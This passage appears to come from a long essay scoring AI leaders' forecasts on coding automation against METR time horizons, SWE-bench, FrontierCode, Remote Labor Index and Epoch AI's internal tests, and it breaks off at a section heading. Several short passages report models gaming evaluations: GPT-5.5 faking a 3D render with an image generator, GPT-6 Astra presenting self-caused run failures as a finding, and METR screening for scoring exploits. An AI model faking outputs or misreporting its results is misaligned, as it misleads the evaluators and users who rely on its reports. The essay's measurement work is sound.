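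Greenblatt thinks the share of merged lines written by AI still has some predictive value and is easier to measure than a speed-up. A rise from a few percent to more than 80% in 15 months clearly reflects a change in how people program. The share becomes less useful as it approaches 100%, since it then has little room to register further progress. Pichai seems to have reached a similar view. According to Fraga (2026), in *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz*, he said in October 2026 that the percentage had lost its relevance at Google, which now tracks productivity and quality instead.

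### Scoring the code forecast

Across the software industry as a whole, the share of code written by AI had not reached Amodei's 90% by September 2025, and it had not reached "essentially all" by March 2026 on any existing measure. At best, the industry-wide forecast might have come true about six months late by Gruber's very broad count.

At Anthropic, the 90% forecast also missed its deadline but came true fairly soon afterwards. The top of the spokesperson's range was 90% in January 2026, and by May the published figure was above 80% on a measure that probably understates Claude's share. A reasonable guess is that sometime between January and May, ten to 14 months after the forecast, Claude's share of the code that people would otherwise have written passed 90%. That fits Greenblatt's estimate of nine to 15 months. Amodei had said only that AI "may" be writing "essentially all" code by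 March 2026. Cherny and Krieger described something like that before the deadline, but Anthropic's published figure doesn't confirm it.

Krishna's estimate of 20–30% was more accurate than Amodei's for the industry in the short run. It is close to what the *Science* study found and to what Microsoft reported. It looks much worse as an estimate of how much code AI could write, because Google had passed 50% within a year.

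### The forecast of "powerful AI"

In the same month as the code forecast, Anthropic made a much bigger forecast in its recommendations to the White House, saying it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. "Powerful AI" is its term for the "country of geniuses in a data center", meaning AI that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, can do anything a remote worker can do, works alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed.

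In a second post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt found that some documents stated this forecast more confidently than others. Anthropic's blog post said "we expect", while its submission to the White House said that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which the blog post cited as its source, said only that they could come as early as 2026 and might take much longer. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei gave two to four years, with 70% or 80% confidence. That range runs from March 2027 to March 2029, beginning at about the end of Anthropic's range.

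The forecast isn't due yet. Greenblatt proposed to call it false if, at the start of July 2027, models obviously couldn't automate AI research, most other scientific research that people can do remotely, or most remote office jobs. To judge the forecast sooner, he took the scenario *AI 2027*, compressed its timeline to about 60% of its length so that powerful AI would arrive in March 2027, and worked out what would have to happen before then.

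| Date | What Anthropic's forecast would require |
|---|---|
| March 2026 | Engineers at AI companies work 1.8 times as fast, and models usually complete tasks that take a person a day |
| June 2026 | Engineers work almost three times as fast, and models usually complete two-week tasks |
| September 2026 | Engineers work about five times as fast, and models usually complete tasks of many months |
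| December 2026 | Models do all or virtually all research engineering |
| February 2027 | Models do all or virtually all AI research |
| March 2027 | Powerful AI |

The December 2026 row nearly matches the "maybe all" in the Davos forecast, at least for engineers at AI companies. Greenblatt thought all this very unlikely because it required progress far faster than the existing trends, and he expected the last few skills that models lacked to be especially hard to add. In October 2025, his median estimate for full automation of research engineering at the leading AI company was the start of 2032, although he considered a date before 2029 plausible.

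His own expectations for early 2027 were more modest. He expected AI to roughly double the speed of research engineering at the leading companies, models to succeed more often than not at tasks that take a skilled engineer a full working day, and AI companies' annualized revenue to be about $100 billion by May.

At least one of these milestones has been passed, and probably all three have. OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached a combined $100 billion by July 2026. In March, Anthropic's researchers estimated that AI was multiplying their output by about four. Anthropic thinks that estimate was somewhat too high, but the true figure could be much lower and still exceed two. By the middle of the year, Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours on METR's tests. Greenblatt suggested halving the time horizon for real work inside AI companies, which gives at least eight hours,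 or one working day.

So Greenblatt was right about the code forecast but too cautious about the following year. Anthropic wasn't right either, because eight hours is far short of the two-week tasks listed in the table for June.

### How company leaders compare with other forecasters

The writer Benjamin Todd (2026) made the broadest comparison in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that most people had expected too little. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, did worst, along with the general public. AI experts did better but also underestimated progress. For the most part, only company leaders were too optimistic, and Todd thinks only slightly. Anyone who had taken their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

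Some forecasts were far too conservative. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026 and had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. Most forecasters expected models to do three-hour tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and models reached that level in April. Todd's own forecasts were more bullish than most but still often too low.

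This result calls for some caution because it fits Todd's 2025 argument that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, although he is open about his own mistakes. The research group Epoch AI also found that the median forecast for 2025 alone was mostly about right. Forecasters expected a score of 40% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, and the result was 40.7%. Their forecast for Cybench, a test of hacking skills, was 20 points too low. The worst underestimates therefore seem to concern 2026, when progress sped up.

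Bold forecasters look much worse on AI Forecast Ledger. By September 2026 it had settled five forecasts and marked four "Missed", including Amodei's on code and one by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The site picks the most prominent predictions, which are probably less reliable than average. It also counts a forecast that comes true eight months late as a miss, whereas Todd would call it a little too optimistic. Amodei's forecast about code at Anthropic fits both descriptions.

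### What this means for the Davos forecast

Amodei's record is a reason to take the direction of the Davos forecast seriously but to distrust its dates. In March 2025, when AI was writing very little of Anthropic's code, he said that AI would soon write nearly all of it, and within about a year AI was writing most of it. But his timeline was too short by a factor of two or three even at Anthropic, and much further off for everyone else.

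The middle of Amodei's range for code was 4.5 months, but that forecast probably took ten to 14 months to come true at Anthropic. The middle of his Davos range is nine months, twice as long, so a proportional delay would give 20 to 28 months, or September 2027 to May 2028. Todd's rule allows more time. If "six months" means six to 18, then "six to 12 months" means six to 36, or July 2026 to January 2029. Only the first fifth of that period falls inside the forecast window.

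These calculations are crude and use very little data. The delay might be longer than estimated, because doing most of an engineer's work is harder than writing 90% of the code, or shorter, because progress has sped up since 2025. Amodei looks less likely than not to be right by 20 January 2027, judging only by his earlier forecasts and not by what models can now do.

The record also affects who should judge the result. Amodei called his code forecast "absolutely true" when the best outside estimate was about 50%, and the meaning of the company's numbers went unexplained until a footnote seven months later. If he or Anthropic announces in January that the Davos forecast has come true, the claim will need a similar explanation of what it means.

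## How long a programming task AI can finish

How much of an engineer's work a model can take over depends partly on how long a task it can finish without help. The evaluator METR measures this with the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. METR's latest report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), puts the horizons of public models at up to 27 hours on a new set of tasks, with horizons doubling about every 3.6 months.

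METR's tasks differ in several ways from an engineer's ordinary work. So although many of the jobs an engineer does take much less than 27 hours, it doesn't follow that models can already do most of them.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The horizon describes how difficult a task is, and has nothing to do with how long the model spends on it. When models succeed, they are usually several times faster than people. METR sets out its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*:

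1. METR's staff choose tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a computer can score.
2. METR pays skilled professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the task is √(2 × 8) = 4 hours long, although the ordinary average is five. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates.
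3. The model makes six attempts at each task, using software that lets it run commands and edit files. Reviewers check for attempts in which it exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task, and reads off the length at which the chance is 50%.

The curve is a logistic one, an S-shape that falls from near 100% on very short tasks to near zero on very long ones:

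p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h/t)))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. If t equals h, the logarithm is zero and p is one half. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average β of roughly 0.6 on METR's original tasks. At that value, each doubling in length divides the odds of success by e^0.6, or about 1.8.

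OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. With β at 0.6, the formula gives these chances:

| Length of task | GPT-5's predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| 17 minutes | 86% |
| 34 minutes | 77% |
| 1 hour 9 minutes | 65% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 4 hours 34 minutes | 35% |
| 9 hours 8 minutes | 23% |

80% reliability means odds of four to one, so β × log₂(h/t) must equal the natural logarithm of 4, or 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives log₂(h/t) = 2.31, so the task must be about a fifth as long as the 50% horizon, or 28 minutes. *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a LessWrong thread, reported at the time that METR's own figure was 25 minutes, so GPT-5's curve was evidently a little flatter than average. By the same rule, a 27-hour horizon at 50% reliability shrinks to about five and a half hours at 80%.

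The curve can fit badly. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of the original results, points to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon of 59 minutes even though it succeeded on about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours. Its failure on every task of two to four hours pulled the whole curve down. Because the curve has only two adjustable numbers, h and β, a model that gets better at the hardest tasks can also end up with a flatter curve and a shorter 80% horizon.

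### From five hours to 27

When Amodei spoke at Davos, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon METR had measured. Two days later, one of the main developers of METR's method published an article on its limitations (METR, 2026). It gave the model's horizon as about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The developer had no idea whether the true value was nearer 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours.

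Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was so wide because METR was running out of tasks that the model couldn't do. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR explained that the set included only 19 software tasks estimated at more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

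METR therefore needed longer tasks, and its November report uses them. The 27-hour figure appears to fit the reported trend if growth is counted from January. Five hours, doubling every 3.6 months for ten months, becomes 5 × 2^(10/3.6), or about 34 hours. Starting from four hours, which is well inside the interval for Opus 4.5, gives 27. But METR plots models by release date, and Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. A full year of doubling from five hours would give 50, so the two endpoints alone would suggest somewhat slower growth than METR's trend.

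Comparing Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February with the 27 hours reached by November may understate progress, because the two figures come from different sets of tasks. The rise implies a doubling time of nearly eight months and falls well short of the 68 hours expected by November. But the new set has more tasks that involve open-ended exploration. A job that takes a person three days can be harder for a model if it involves some exploration than if it has a precise specification. A model could therefore have a shorter horizon on the new set without being any less capable.

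Even a modest change in the tasks changes the estimates. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its earlier task set and recalculated the horizons of 14 models. The new estimates differed somewhat from the old ones but generally stayed within the old confidence intervals. That is less reassuring when the intervals are as wide as the one for Opus 4.5.

Outside checks give more support to the trend than to any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The check also couldn't rule out that METR gave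 the harder tasks to stronger people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they should and affect the trend itself.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) questioned whether each doubling of the time horizon represents the same amount of progress. Using results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks, Fithian found that tasks which take people between two and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling. This makes some of the early growth in horizons look less impressive, but all the growth since Davos has been above 30 minutes, where each doubling seems to represent a similar amount of progress.

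### What else METR found in November

On METR's coding and optimization tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who tried them. In an optimization task, the goal is to get the best possible result on some measure, such as a program's speed, so METR can compare a model's result directly with a person's. A model's horizon is based on a 50% success rate, but people fail some of these tasks too. METR leaves their failures out when it calculates how long a task is, and ErnestScribbler found that counting them would lengthen models' horizons by 28–47%.

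METR also tried to test models' judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI. METR's staff scored the evaluations and considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

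Models are also improving at this kind of work. METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, and those of a year earlier "clearly below the bar". A model can clear the bar without producing anything useful, because a competent design may still not be worth the staff's time to run. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the report, expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

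Few software engineers design AI evaluations or grade philosophy, so these results don't directly measure how much of their work AI can do. But designing an evaluation requires deciding what to measure and what counts as a good result. The engineer with the late refunds makes similar decisions when she works out what "late" means and what her tests should check. Sayash Kapoor, who argued alongside Narayanan that deciding what to build is hard to automate, told MIT Technology Review that the weak results on open-ended tasks were unsurprising.

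### Cotra's forecast

On 14 January 2026, six days before Davos, Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the best measured horizon at the end of the year, with a 60% chance that it would be between 15 and 40 hours. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019, and at that rate the best would grow from five hours to somewhat less than 20. She set her median higher because recent growth might have been faster.

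By 5 March Cotra thought this was much too low. Opus 4.6 had arrived only two and a half months after Opus 4.5 with more than twice its horizon, and she no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of 24-hour tasks after ten more months. She guessed that the true horizon on the kind of software tasks METR uses would be over 100 hours by the end of the year, though she doubted that METR could build tasks to measure it.

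METR's November figure of 27 hours is much closer to Cotra's first forecast than to her correction. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, it would grow to about 35 hours by 31 December, still inside her original range. This doesn't show that the correction was wrong, because she was forecasting performance on tasks like the old ones and METR has since changed to harder ones. But anyone who extrapolated from the February result would have predicted a higher number than METR eventually published. The original forecast also had the advantage of being about the measured horizon, which METR could publish, rather than the true one.

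### SWE-bench and its successors

Before time horizons became popular, most people compared coding models by their scores on SWE-bench, a benchmark that academic researchers released in 2023. The researchers collected bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects, along with the code changes that had resolved them. For each task, a model receives the old code and the text of the report or request, and has to edit the code to resolve it. The model solves the task if the edited code passes all the project's tests, including some that failed before the original change.

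SWE-bench is now saturated, meaning leading models score too high for it to measure much further progress. A commenter in the *tdko's Shortform* thread put the best score at about 75% when GPT-5 came out, up from roughly 64% that spring, and models have improved a lot since. Most of the tasks are short. Some of the remaining failures may be due to the tests, which can reject a correct solution because it differs from the original one. The original fixes are also public, so they may be in models' training data.

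A pass doesn't mean that the project would accept the change, either. According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), human maintainers rejected half of the pull requests that had passed SWE-bench's tests, for poor code quality or for breaking the project's conventions. The report covers models up to Opus 4.6, so current ones may do better. Still, reviewers who turn down half of a model's passing work are doing a lot of engineering that the score doesn't measure.

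Several newer benchmarks are harder. SWE-bench Pro keeps the format but uses larger changes and includes private codebases, which models are less likely to have seen. In *MirrorCode*, which O'Connell (2026) introduced for Epoch AI, a model must rebuild a whole program without access to its source code. This is a much bigger job than fixing one bug, but it is unusually well specified because the original program defines what the new one should do. A good score would be strong evidence that models can carry out a large project once someone has decided what the program should do, but little evidence that they can make that decision themselves.

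OpenAI's SWE-Lancer tests models on freelance programming jobs with real prices. OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate, although one would expect expensive jobs to take longer and therefore be harder. METR's developer wrote in January that the reason for the missing correlation was still unclear. Length seems to predict difficulty well on METR's tasks, but it may be less predictive for jobs that people pay for.

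### From a 27-hour task to an engineer's job

If a team's work resembled METR's tasks, a model with a 27-hour horizon would fulfill much of the Davos forecast. Suppose again that the team has 80 small fixes of half an hour each and 20 larger changes of eight hours each. With β at 0.6, the formula gives the model a 97% chance of finishing each fix and 74% for each change. It would complete 92% of the tasks and 79% of the hours of work.

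Real work differs from METR's tasks, mostly in ways that make it harder for the model. METR's tasks come with clean specifications, so somebody has already done the work that takes up the engineer's morning, when she asks the support and finance teams about refunds. METR's original research found that models did worse on "messier" tasks, and METR lists several features of ordinary jobs that its tasks leave out, such as working with other people. None of the tasks in the set it was using in January involved any back-and-forth with a person.

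A computer also has to be able to check the answer, and models tend to be best at such tasks because developers can train them on these. METR found that performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of relying on the automatic score. Evaluators also find many failures when they judge paid freelance projects or Epoch AI's own research tasks by professional standards.

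METR's human times come from people who have never seen the code before, whom METR compares to new hires or freelancers. An engineer who has looked after the refund system for three years might need only two hours for a task that takes a newcomer eight. METR would call it an eight-hour task, but a model that completes it saves her at most two hours.

If a model fails half of its longest tasks, someone has to find out which ones failed. METR's developer says some work isn't worth automating unless the model succeeds at least 98% of the time, because errors are harmful and hard to spot. Changes to the code that pays out refunds might be an example. Extending the curve to 98%, with the same β, reduces a 27-hour horizon to 18 minutes. This calculation is only an illustration, since METR says it would need far more tasks, and better ones, to measure reliability at that level. But it shows how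 much the length of task a model can finish depends on the failure rate an employer can tolerate.

This suggests that the horizon on a team's own work is shorter than 27 hours, but estimates of how much shorter vary widely. Redwood Research estimates that horizons are two or three times shorter on real work inside AI companies, which would reduce the figure to as little as nine hours. Naam (2026) argues for a far larger gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data that OpenAI and Google have published about how their staff use AI. Naam's ratios imply that models reach 80% reliability only on tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Multiplying by five to convert to 50% reliability gives a horizon of an hour or less.

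| Horizon on the team's own work | Fixes finished, of 80 | Changes finished, of 20 | Share of tasks | Share of hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 hours | 78 | 15 | 92% | 79% |
| 9 hours | 74 | 11 | 84% | 61% |
| 1 hour | 52 | 3 | 54% | 24% |

With a nine-hour horizon, the model still does most of the work, whether measured in tasks or hours. With a one-hour horizon, it does barely half of the tasks and about a quarter of the hours. Its share of the hours passes half at a horizon of about five hours. The table leaves out the time people spend writing instructions and checking results, which overstates the model's contribution. It also counts a failed attempt as no help even when it leaves a useful draft, which understates that contribution.

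There are reasons to doubt the one-hour figure. The headline gap of 133 times is inflated because Naam compares the companies' data with a projected METR horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability, about five times the five and a half hours that METR's November result implies. OpenAI's 12 minutes is still about 27 times shorter than five and a half hours. The OpenAI data also concern research work, which may be more open-ended than most software engineering. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the requests may have been impossible for anyone. If a fifth of them were, no model could reach 80% on tasks of any length.

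Still, the direction of the result is hard to dismiss, because OpenAI itself reported that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original set. Naam has little data from Anthropic, the company Amodei was talking about, which may be ahead of the other two. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) addresses that company directly, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

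### Retries, teams of agents and the trend

A model that succeeds half the time can do better by trying again, but the gain is limited because models tend to fail the same tasks repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance, three attempts would succeed at least once 87.5% of the time. But METR found that on tasks of around two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Three attempts would therefore raise its overall success rate from 50% to about 63%, and no number of attempts would get it much past 67%.

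Retrying also works only if something can tell a success from a failure. If a program has thorough tests, a computer can check each attempt overnight at little cost. But a change to a refund system might pass its tests and still pay some customers twice. A person has to catch that mistake, and ten attempts mean ten changes to review.

Teams of agents offer a way around the length limit. Cotra argues that long projects are easier to divide than short ones. A one-hour debugging session is hard to split among five people because each step depends on the last, but a month-long project usually benefits from a design document and separate pieces that different people can work on. If most very long projects are collections of jobs that take a week or two, agents that could reliably do an 80-hour task might complete projects of any size, with some acting as managers and others doing the individual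 jobs.

She doubts this will fully work. People on a project benefit from an intuitive sense of the whole that a list of tickets can't capture, and splitting six months of work cleanly enough for workers without that sense might itself take two months. But agents are cheap and can write far more documentation than any human team would tolerate, so she thinks the approach could work for a surprisingly large class of software. By March, agents had built a web browser and a C compiler, jobs that would take a person weeks or months. Both had extremely clear specifications, and the results were imperfect.

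A team of agents helps less with the other gaps. More agents can read more of the codebase, which reduces the newcomer's disadvantage. They can't work out from the code alone what the finance team means by "late", though they could ask. A team may also make fewer but more serious mistakes. METR's developer warns that doubling the horizon doesn't double the degree of automation, because a model that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each failure will take a person longer to sort out.

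Finally, horizons are still growing. Amodei's window ends on 20 January 2027, two months after METR's report, and at the current rate the horizon would grow from 27 hours to about 40 in that time. For the team in the example, that would raise the share of hours from 79% to 84%, so growth in the remaining weeks matters much less than how far METR's tasks differ from real ones. If that difference is only threefold, the trend would close it in about six months.

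It isn't clear that the trend applies to real work. Epoch AI found that AI progress accelerated around the release of the first reasoning models in 2024, which work through a problem at length before answering, but cautioned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are hard to check. Naam finds that the horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than projections from METR's data would suggest. Even if that horizon doubled every 3.6 months from one hour in October 2026, it would take more than eight months to reach the five hours at which a model does half of the example team's work, which would be around the middle of 2027, several months too late for the Davos forecast.

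## Whole projects judged by professional standards

A passing test shows that a program behaves correctly in the cases somebody thought to check. A client or colleague who accepts the work makes the broader judgment that it does what they needed and that they are willing to pay for it or maintain it. Suppose an agent speeds up the online shop's refunds by copying 400 lines out of the payments system. Every test passes and customers get their money on time. The engineer who reviews the change might still reject it, because somebody would have to make every correction to those lines twice.

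Amodei's forecast was about the whole job, so it is correct only if AI can produce work that people accept. This is slow and expensive to test, because someone with the right skills usually has to examine each result or write criteria for a good one in advance. In tests from late 2026, the best model met the standard between 0% and about 50% of the time, depending on the kind of work and how strict the standard was.

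### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest of these tests, with 240 freelance projects in 23 fields. Each project comes with the client's brief, any files the client supplied, and the work a paid professional delivered. An AI agent gets the brief and the files and does the project. Human evaluators then compare its work with the professional's, based on what a paying client would accept. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good as the professional's.

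Very little of this work is software engineering. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* lists 3D modeling, architecture, graphic design, video, audio, data analysis and web apps among the kinds of work, and only the web apps are clearly software. An agent could be an excellent programmer and still fail to make what two of the clients wanted, a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone and a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company.

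| Model | Scores published | Automation rate | Projects, of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best agent at launch | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | Mid-2026 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Mid-2026 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Mid-2026 | 15.8% | 38 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About 21% each | About 50 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 |

Anthropic, which sells the winning model, published the November scores in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The Center for AI Safety published the mid-2026 scores, and its partner Scale Labs runs the human evaluations for the index.

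Scores depend heavily on whether people do the judging. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge, an agent that opened both sets of files and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. The researchers adjusted it until it agreed with human evaluators about older models, then tried it on two newer ones. It gave 17.9% to GPT-5.5, nearly three times the score from human evaluators, and 18.8% to Opus 4.8, more than twice the human score. One project shows how such a judge can go wrong. GPT-5.5 had to model a bathroom in 3D and produce realistic pictures of it. It made a crude, untextured model and faked the picture with an image generator, which a judge could discover only by opening and inspecting the 3D file.

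Fable 5.2's 41.3% seems unlikely to have come from that automated judge, which was already giving 18% or 19% to much weaker models and so would probably have given Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra well over 21%. If it did, the human figure might be only 14–18%. With 240 projects, chance alone could move Fable 5.2's score by about six points in either direction, much less than its lead over the other two.

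In the mid-2026 round, agents had up to 24 hours for each project, a computer with more than 30 professional applications, and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. A second agent criticized each result as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it. The Center found this especially useful because agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work. Some of the improvement since launch therefore comes from a better setup around the model. It still counts toward the Davos forecast, which can fairly be read to include teams of agents.

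Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, singled out this result as the large, important one in the release and thought it was enough to show that the model could handle previously impossible tasks. Mowshowitz also found Fable 5.2 no better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes. These findings can both be true because most everyday requests are much easier than a complete commission.

Fable 5.2 still fell short on 141 of the 240 projects, so even the best model doesn't do most of this work. The success rate may be higher for software alone. The Center names coding among the kinds of work that can take a person hours and a model minutes. In mid-2026 models still couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly. Across the whole index, projects that took professionals longer were no harder for the models, unlike the tasks METR uses to measure time horizons. A project's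 difficulty seems to depend on the kind of skill it needs, and many of the skills that make projects hard, such as judging how a ring looks, rarely come up in software engineering.

The index is also easier than an engineer's job in one way, because a freelancer's work ends at delivery. The agent doesn't have to fix the web app when it goes down at night or add a feature six months later.

### Epoch AI's own work

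Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's jobs, starting with that of the researcher Anson Ho. His *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), published two weeks after Davos, argues that complex benchmarks are a poor way to predict when AI will be able to do people's jobs, even when experts have worked hard to make the tasks realistic. Ho instead tried to hand over tasks from his own job, and the AI failed all of them.

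Epoch then expanded the experiment. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a set of tasks that employees do regularly, including planning research projects, running pilot experiments and designing graphics. The models have to gather context and use tools as an employee would. Staff grade each result by hand against a rubric of what they would expect from a colleague. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely automate the task. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared the lead with an average of 65%.

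In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for six models, including the two newest. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. None of the six met the employee standard on any task. Two Claude models reached the level Epoch would expect from a contractor, each on a task that involved analyzing a data center.

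The models shared several faults. On research tasks, they reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, a serious weakness in an agent that is supposed to check itself. In the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about those models' abilities. A software engineer would make the same kind of mistake if she set the clock wrong on her test system and then reported that all the refunds were late.

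A model that scores 82% on a task with 20 requirements misses three or four of them, and somebody has to find out which. The easy requirements may also account for most of the score, so the model may have done less than 82% of the work. Hong and colleagues found that models could suggest promising directions for research but struggled to turn them into experiments that anyone could carry out.

The finding that models failed every task slightly understates their ability, because Epoch removes tasks once models can do them. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task after Fable 5.1 began producing an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

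Epoch's work also differs from software engineering. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones that required judgment or learning a style from examples. The results are therefore less informative about writing code than about deciding what to build and delivering something people can rely on, the parts of engineering that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to resist automation.

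A model's general ability is an unreliable guide to its software engineering ability. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra beat Fable 5.1 166 to 164 on Epoch's overall index but trailed it 164 to 167 on software engineering. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern on 206 tasks in 11 fields, from chip design to law. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, but they judged it bad at software engineering.

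### Whether a maintainer would merge the code

Studies of pull requests come closer to an engineer's job. In the SWE-bench study, four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests and rejected half of those that had passed the benchmark's tests. When they would have requested changes, they gave the main reason, which was that the code didn't do its basic job, broke something else, or was too low in quality. If half of the passing changes are unacceptable, a benchmark score of 60% means that maintainers would accept the model's fixes for about 30% of issues.

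That probably understates how useful the other changes were. Maintainers also ask human contributors to revise and resubmit their work. An agent can do the same, so a first rejection may take ten minutes of a reviewer's time rather than a day of an engineer's.

Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, published in June 2026, describes a newer benchmark that builds maintainers' standards into the score. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks based on projects they maintain and spent over 40 hours on each task. Cognition sells a coding agent, so it has a commercial interest in how such agents are measured. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, an agent gets a codebase and a description of one problem, and works on it alone. The graders then run tests the agent hasn't seen and apply a maintainer's rubric, which covers whether the change works, whether it breaks anything else, and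 whether it follows the project's style and conventions.

On the second version of the benchmark, Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, GPT-6 Astra 42.8% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 41.1% (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). The comparison isn't quite even, because Fable ran at a higher effort setting than Carbon, which let it use more computing on each task.

More computing doesn't always raise scores. Fable 5.2 cost an average of $44.70 per task at its maximum setting and scored lower than it did one setting below. At a more modest setting it cost $6.72, about the same as four minutes of an engineer's time at $100 an hour. The main expense of a failed attempt is therefore the time a person spends finding out that it failed.

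The maintainers chose challenging problems, so an agent would presumably do better than 49.1% on the routine fixes that fill much of an engineer's week. Whether 49.1% is good enough depends on how much human help the forecast allows. The loose version of the Davos forecast lets people review and correct the model's output, so a model that gets half of the hard problems right and leaves a usable draft of many others could well be doing most of the work. The middle version requires that people rarely have to correct anything, so a model wouldn't meet it if reviewers had to send back half of its changes.

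Like METR's tasks, these problems come with a description, so the benchmark doesn't test whether an agent can find out what users need.

### Whether the code lasts

Code that a maintainer accepts today may still cause trouble later. The engineer who fixed the refunds had to return a week later because refunds in foreign currencies had stopped working. The time needed for that second repair depends partly on how clear the code from the first one is. To measure this properly, researchers would have to follow similar changes by people and by AI for several months, counting the bugs, the changes undone and the hours later engineers spent on the code.

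Evidence of this kind is hard to find for the models of 2026, and for the newest ones it can't exist yet. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, so on 6 December the oldest code customers have from it is less than four weeks old. That code will be about ten weeks old when the forecast window closes, so people will have to score the Davos forecast before they can know how well the best models' code holds up.

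For now, the nearest substitute for measuring how easy code is to maintain over time is the part of FrontierCode that covers more than correctness. Its graders consider whether a change comes with good tests, stays within its scope and matches the rest of the code. Maintainers care about these qualities because they make later work easier. But the grades are only predictions about maintenance, made by people who know the project, and nobody has yet had time to check them against what happens to the newest models' code.

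### Large programs with little supervision

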